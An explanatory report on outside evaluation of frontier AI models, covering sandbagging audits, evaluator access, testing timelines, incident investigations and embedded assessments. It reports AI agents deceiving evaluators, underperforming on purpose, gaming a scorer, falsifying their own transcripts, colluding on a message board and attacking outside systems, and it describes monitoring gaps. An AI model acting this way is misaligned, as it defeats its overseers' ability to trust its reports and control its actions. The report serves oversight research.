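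Evaluators face a harder test when a model deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at AISI between two teams. The first team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

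In the first round, the second team had 160 person-hours. It could prompt the models and run probes on their activations, but could not fine-tune them. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly.

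Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This matters a great deal for an accusation of sandbagging but hardly at all for a capability evaluation, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier failures.

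The case for giving evaluators access to a model's internals is weakest for hidden tendencies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 secret behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them to deny it when asked. An AI investigator examined each model with different tools and then made ten guesses about its secret behaviour.

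The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. With that tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

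Sometimes the tool found the right clue but the investigator failed to use it. One model tended to write code that passed only the specific tests it was given. A tool that reads activations picked up patterns related to programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and they expect more capable models to fail this way less often.

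These results still support giving outside testers more access than the public product provides. In the methods that worked best, the tester writes the start of the model's reply or drops the chat format altogether, which many commercial interfaces don't allow. Developers could offer these controls without revealing the model's activations.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason internal tools can look better than they are. If a model will explain itself truthfully, an evaluator may only need to ask. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models explained the rule honestly, some gave no explanation and some gave a false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the rest.

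When the explanations were honest, reading them worked at least as well as any tool that examines the model's internals. When they were missing or false, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several popular tools for interpreting activations gave no reliable benefit.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering, an internal method, often revealed substantial bias in models where the usual comparison of outputs had found little. A different output test then confirmed the bias. This is good evidence for steering, but it also means that a better output test could have found the bias.

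Most of these experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that such results can vary with how the researchers trained the model and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The results probably overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind can leave easily read traces, so a tendency that developed gradually over ordinary training could be harder to find.

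### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, published a different argument for white-box access. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, asking it more questions will produce more good behaviour. Evaluators would then have to look inside the model or change how it represents its situation.

Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3 provides some of the evidence that a model's beliefs about being tested affect its behaviour. Removing remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

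Reading the chain of thought does not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. In AISI tests cited by O'Brien, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Anthropic found a similar gap by examining Mythos Preview's internals. Apollo reports that Anthropic's internal methods detected the model recognising a test without writing so at a rate of 6.5%, while the model wrote that it recognised a test at a rate of 0.8%. When Anthropic weakened the activation patterns linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

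Apollo concludes from this that evaluators should assume models always recognize tests and that this always affects black-box results. It wants evaluators to be able to read the raw chain of thought, fine-tune the model, test versions with fewer safeguards, and access activations whenever sandbagging or test recognition is plausible. If a developer's own staff steered a model to make it less aware of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

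The evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access but doesn't require access to activations. Evaluators need access to the model's internals only to detect recognition that it doesn't write down. Results from a handful of models also don't justify "always", although it is a sensible working assumption for propensity tests, where missing a danger can have serious consequences.

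Developers can object that deep access puts their secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues accept that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. They think developers can limit the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers. Providing access also takes staff time, which may be scarcest just before a release.

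A third objection is that the tools are not good enough to justify the risk. Apollo argues that it is harder to suppress signals in a model's activations through training than to change what the model writes. That may be true, but in AISI's sandbagging contest, a habit as simple as using double negatives was enough to set off the probes. Sheshadri and colleagues also found raw internal data too long and noisy for their investigator to use without several rounds of filtering. An evaluator with a week to test a model might learn more from a better prompting interface.

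The request for parity holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on the tools being mature. If a developer relies on steering to claim that its model is safe, outsiders need to steer the model to check the claim. The developer could offer steering as a switch on its interface without handing over activations, but evaluators would still have to trust that it had found the right pattern to weaken.

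### The time evaluators received

Deep access helps evaluators little if they don't have time to use it. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods given in system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked the results and advises readers to consult the original documents. The table combines that list with dates from other sources.

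| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; first checkpoint 10 July, preliminary results 1 August | miclchen |
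| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week; AISI's access began 22 September | Charnock and colleagues; Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks; first checkpoint 4 November, preliminary findings 14 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
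| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, 2 to 9 April | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Four unnamed red-teaming organisations | More than a month, from 3 June | OpenAI's system card |
| Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days, after agreeing on 5 | NPR |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come near the 20-business-day minimum. For GPT-5, 20 weekdays passed from METR's first checkpoint to the day before release, but METR delivered its preliminary results on the seventeenth of those weekdays. The long period for Sol went to jailbreak testing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships on Sol and on Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, but doesn't give the length of either.

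Some companies claim to have given testers more time. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous testing period was between three and five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Neither named its testers, so outsiders cannot confirm the figures. Charnock and colleagues reviewed public documents and found no company that appeared to have given testers more than 20 business days.

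Calendar dates can make a test sound longer than it was. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included a weekend, leaving six weekdays. Evaluators may also receive a new checkpoint partway through, or need part of the time to get their software working with the developer's interface.

In two weeks of work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran the model on its standard tasks, reviewed failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also tried other software for running the model as an agent, in case its own was limiting the model's performance, but did not complete a like-for-like comparison in that time. It judged that neither the faulty tasks nor the choice of software would change its finding of low risk.

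More time and better access can noticeably improve an evaluation. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, ahead of the model's release on 5 February, and expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop.

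## Access to training records, usage data and incident logs

An evaluator with a year and full access to a model's internals still could not answer some basic questions about it, such as whether an earlier version lied to its testers, how the developer responded if it did, and whether the model has already broken into someone else's computer system. The answers are in the developer's files, which outsiders rarely see.

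### How the developer trained the model

Much of a modern model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule, or reward, can teach behaviour that nobody intended. If a coding task gives full marks whenever the tests pass, a model may learn to tamper with the tests. An evaluator who finds the finished model cheating needs to see the training tasks and scoring rules to check whether it learned to cheat this way, and to judge whether the developer's fix addresses the cause.

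Access to training data also helps evaluators judge how far to trust a good result. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks. Someone who could search the training data for tasks resembling the benchmarks could judge this much better.

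Developers guard this material because a rival who learned which tasks and rewards had produced a strong model could copy them without paying for the failed experiments.

Other records show what the developer changed during training. Suppose an early checkpoint lies about its work in 5% of test runs, the developer adds training that penalises those lies, and the next checkpoint never lies in the same test. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned not to lie only in situations like those where it was penalised. Redwood Research notes that an alignment assessment is reliable only if training hasn't left misbehaviour in place but made it harder to detect. A tester who has only the final model gets the same clean result in both cases, while one who knows the training history can focus on situations unlike those in the corrective training.

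Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should see this history. Apollo wants assessors to be able to examine earlier checkpoints, the training tasks, the model's attempts at them, the reward signals, the example answers the model learned to imitate, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Records of those responses are probably the most awkward for a company to hand over, since they amount to a list of faults and of decisions about whether to fix them.

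Answering an evaluator's questions is easier for a developer than opening its files. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a set of questions called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. A checklist reveals little confidential information, but the evaluator has to trust the answers, as METR trusted OpenAI's account of how it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

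The developer's test results help with questions about trends because they cover models that the public has never used. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic depended on them. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that METR saw scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones more capable than any on sale. Around October 2025, those scores began rising about twice as fast. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

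No amount of testing on a single model could have produced that estimate. However, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the faster progress might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence in METR's report because rivals would value records like these.

### What the model has done in use

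Usage data show how a model behaves when nothing about the session looks like a test. OpenAI, for example, used old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules. Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing usage data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and business plans, and few expect an outside evaluator to read what they wrote. A developer could run the evaluator's search itself and share only the counts, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer's search.

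Sharing records of a company's own use of its models doesn't expose customers' private data, but it does expose the company's code and research plans. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models in-house. The report's main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

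Flagged behaviour is the part of the usage record that a monitoring program or a user has marked as suspicious. It shows an evaluator what the developer already knows and, if the record includes the follow-up, whether anyone acted on the flags. Developers have a security reason to keep it private, because an attacker who learned what triggers the monitor could avoid doing it. The monitor also can't flag what it can't detect, so a small number of flags may mean that the model behaves well or that the monitor works poorly.

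An incident log lists confirmed failures, so an evaluator can use it to check whether the same problem keeps happening. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forty-four failures from several companies are much harder to dismiss as chance than a single escape from a test environment. To calculate how often such failures happen, an evaluator would also need the companies to disclose how many sessions they ran.

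Companies have reasons not to volunteer such a log. It can embarrass them and reveal weaknesses they have not yet fixed, and it may create legal trouble. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, warned that a criminal complaint from a hacked organisation would oblige prosecutors to investigate. By September 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. Evaluators can't request the file on an incident that nobody outside the company has heard of, so access to the complete log matters more than access to any single case.

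Staff can explain what the files leave out, such as who chose the data in a folder or whether anyone checks the alarms at weekends. They may also know of problems that nobody logged. But confidentiality agreements usually stop them from telling outsiders, and the people who know most about an incident are often busy dealing with it.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

The size of a usage log is itself an advantage, as an illustration with invented figures shows. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average. The chance of missing it in a test is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for every run:

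- 300 test runs miss it 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).
- 3,000 test runs miss it 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).
- A million real sessions contain about 1,000 cases.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about three times as many runs as the average number of sessions between occurrences. If the behaviour occurs once in a million sessions, the tester needs about three million runs. A popular product could generate that many sessions through normal use.

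The calculation assumes that the behaviour occurs equally often in tests and in real sessions. Skilled testers can make it more likely to appear in tests by building situations that tend to trigger it. It is less likely to appear if the model can detect tests and behaves well in them.

Having 1,000 cases in the log helps only if someone can recognise them. If a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, it produces 900 real cases and almost 10,000 false alarms. A person reading the flagged sessions then finds a real case about once in every twelve, which is tedious but possible. But if nobody has thought of the behaviour, the monitor won't be set up to detect it, and the 1,000 cases will stay in the log unread. Deliberate tests have less of this problem because the tester knows in advance what the session is about.

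### What METR asks developers to share

METR has moved from general requests for information towards specific ones. In June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* set out the information METR thought would make those risks visible. In its *November 2025 Progress Report*, METR said that in 2026 it aimed to begin tracking unintended model behaviour systematically over time.

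After the Hugging Face breach, METR made a much more demanding proposal. In a post of 28 July 2026, it urged AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause in training and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it.

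METR asked for several kinds of access to match:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts (records of everything an agent did and wrote), or the environments in which it worked
- interviews with staff
- permission to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents happened in training.

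Using classifiers could ease the worry about trade secrets, because the data can stay on the developer's computers while the investigator receives only a count. For deeper investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see how its behaviour changes. These tests would give the best evidence of cause, but few companies would retrain a large model just to satisfy an outsider. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could get basic facts to the public sooner.

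In October 2026 METR extended the idea from single disasters to a regular alignment assessment. Assessors would need the incident log to analyse a developer's incidents together. To check whether training is hiding worse misalignment, they would probably also need records of what the developer trained the model to stop doing.

Practice was some way behind. In the same month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment using only the company's internal report. The review was done under an arrangement that predated Anthropic's offer of wider access.

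### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the July breach: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry planned for two days at OpenAI's premises that took six, over three visits. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

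The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what their instructions were, in what order events happened, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid what they did, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They requested data, and OpenAI supplied it in stages. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

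| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then 200 more | No confident conclusions; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5 to 6 August | The same 285 or so | The set covered only a minority of the activity in the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 in all | The set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |

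To measure how much of the transcript record was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then collected a fuller set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact moment of writing and believed they had identified the writers of six more.

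Requesting a random sample is useful for any outsider who depends on a company to choose the files, because the sample can expose gaps left by selective disclosure. It worked in this inquiry because OpenAI kept answering the requests. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have been based on a small part of the evidence.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had originally reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking test. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check their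 transcripts for cheating. The investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. They estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments. An earlier AI search for deception had missed these. A search designed to find them turned up at least 96 cases but missed some by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators therefore had trouble recognising the behaviour in the logs and could not fully trust the logs themselves. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

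Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators also ran twelve AI searches over the full set of transcripts, but had no time to read much of the output from three of them.

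Using Sol to read the transcripts is also uncomfortable because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have spotted one. They also found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. But they could not have examined this much material in the time available without AI help. The counts of agents and messages seem fairly reliable, since the investigators could check them in several ways. Their impressions of the agents' motives and how well they cooperated depend more on which passages Sol selected.

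The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained the access to do so by 19 July. They also could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody tested whether those agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

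The agreement also kept the investigators from examining the cause of the breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not check this. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, well before the period under review. Of the items on METR's wish list of 28 July, the investigators got the transcripts and the interviews but not the main model or the training data. They could describe the breach in detail but could not determine whether it would happen again.

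### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic's own agent incidents led to an inquiry on broader terms. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests that accidentally gave the models internet access. On 9 September 2026, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first review had missed a set of sessions. In the same announcement, Anthropic said METR would investigate all four incidents, according to Reuters.

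The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for earlier signs of the same behaviour, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The missed sessions are a good argument for such terms, since an inquiry limited to the incidents Anthropic had found by July would not have found the fourth.

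METR has to check Anthropic's preliminary findings on that incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to quit, and then attacked a stranger's machine. SC Media reports that the model considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model answered 79% of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and otherwise that the machine was real but still part of the exercise.

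If that is right, the model was reckless and mistaken rather than knowingly attacking an outsider, which would call for a different remedy. But this is Anthropic's interpretation, and a model's later answers are weak evidence of what it believed at the time. The transcripts are better evidence, and METR can read them itself. Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, built the evaluations in all four cases and may hold some of the relevant records.

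The eight weeks after the announcement ended on 4 November. As of late November, METR's list of updates included no report from the inquiry, but the list also omits some published METR reports, including the one on Hugging Face.

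## Evaluators who work inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to systems, documents and staff as an employee doing similar work. They can look for records themselves, whereas the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to ask OpenAI for every batch and did not have most of the relevant records until their third visit.

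### What evaluators can reach from inside

Inside the company, a model may have permission to edit code or start training runs. Tests through an interface don't show what the model can do there, or whether anyone would notice if it misused that permission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can judge such risks properly only from inside the company. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, published the paper on 21 September. Its lead author, Jacob Charnock, also led the work on three access levels described earlier.

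Evaluators who work inside the company can read the code that determines which agents it monitors. They can stage harmless misbehaviour to see whether the live monitoring system raises an alarm and who responds. They can check the company's published figures against the internal documents behind them. They can also learn about unwritten habits by talking to staff and sitting in on meetings.

In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's systems from inside the company, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for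 remote testers, but the copy might not have had the same flaw, and it would have gone out of date as the original changed.

OpenAI's monitoring shows why a published figure is a poor substitute for direct inspection. The company had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. The high coverage applied to a different kind of activity, and an outsider who knew only the percentage could not have found the gap. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests for sufficiently capable models.

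Working on site can also be safer for the developer. Remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them might be able to copy the model or remove its protections. When evaluators work on site, the developer can issue its own laptops and keep them in the building.

Evaluators who work in a company's office can overhear conversations and see screens that have nothing to do with their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, seating them away from unrelated teams and restricting what they take off site.

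Developers also face a legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order a developer to hand over an evaluator's notes. As long as assessments are voluntary, only companies that invite evaluators in take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but they acknowledge that this imbalance could put developers off.

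### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an assessment starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
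| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | Until continuous work is feasible, on a schedule and after major events |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
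| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also government |

Evaluators would check whether monitoring covers the activity that matters and recognises harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the alarms in time. The review stage is easy to neglect, and Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated the human review in its own monitoring.

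Security controls limit the damage when monitoring fails, for instance by blocking an agent's access to the internet or the model weights. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had examined these controls, so it is uncertain how well such an assessment would work.

Evaluators working on alignment would track a model throughout its training. The share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Testing only the finished model would not reveal that rise. The evaluators would also assess whether the developer's methods for keeping models aligned are likely to work on the models it expects to have in three, six and twelve months.

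A company's automated tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic's tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model the company calls Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

The three sources of information are useful mainly because evaluators can check them against one another. Evaluators may read in a document that staff review every serious alarm within an hour, hear from staff that nobody works on alarms at weekends, and then check the system's records to find out which is true. Charnock and colleagues want the developer to give evaluators any further information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

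They favour continuous assessment because a company's internal systems change too fast for the findings of a short review to stay valid. They point to the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and to a US banking regulator with a permanent presence at the largest banks. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company's staff, so colleagues based outside the company should review their findings from time to time.

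The comparison with inspectors at banks and power plants supports permanent access, but those inspectors work for regulators with legal powers, while an AI evaluator is there because the company agreed to it. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would prevent this, but they are hard to combine with vetting and supervision.

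The terms should protect evaluators from pressure. Evaluators who hope to work for the developer one day have a reason to soften a bad finding. One remedy is a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator can't take a job with the company they assessed or with its competitors. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised. Evaluators should also disclose financial, professional and personal ties. Charnock and colleagues oppose excluding everyone with past links to a developer, because few people have the necessary skills.

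They also suggest that developers promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and that agreements preserve any legal right to blow the whistle.

They want evaluators to have the final say over the content of published reports. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable, and evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. Some developers might be more willing to take part if they could withdraw before publication, but the worst findings would then be the most likely to go unpublished. Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that developers can't block publication.

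Publishing a finding doesn't oblige the company to act on it. Anthropic quickly acted on some of the serious problems that METR found in March, but METR's report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and unresolved concerns to go to the board or a similar body. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out.

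### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

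Amodei's pledge was specific enough for outsiders to check, but it let Anthropic cut commercially sensitive material from reports. That exception could matter a great deal because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging its models' risks, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as a recurring source of dispute between evaluators and developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to the same report, though a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had recently become more open.

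Anthropic announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what the company removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

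Keeping the architecture secret protects one of a developer's most valuable assets, but it could limit what METR learns. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which is difficult if the evaluators don't know what has changed.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
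- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic was also working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

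In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that a team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that some important material would go unreviewed. He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, get whole teams of rotating examiners. Krell works for a security vendor and had no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his argument, since its three investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

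Anthropic has therefore kept the main part of Amodei's promise through its work with METR. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded assessments in September but did not commit to hosting one. Google and Meta had answered METR's questions for its *Frontier Risk Report* that spring, but METR did embedded work for the report only at Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI promised independent evaluations under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that the US government announced in September.

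### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI hosted a second group of outsiders while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose whether OpenAI had redacted it.

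On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said each would receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documents and discussions with staff.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and look for what OpenAI calls subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

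1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind it.

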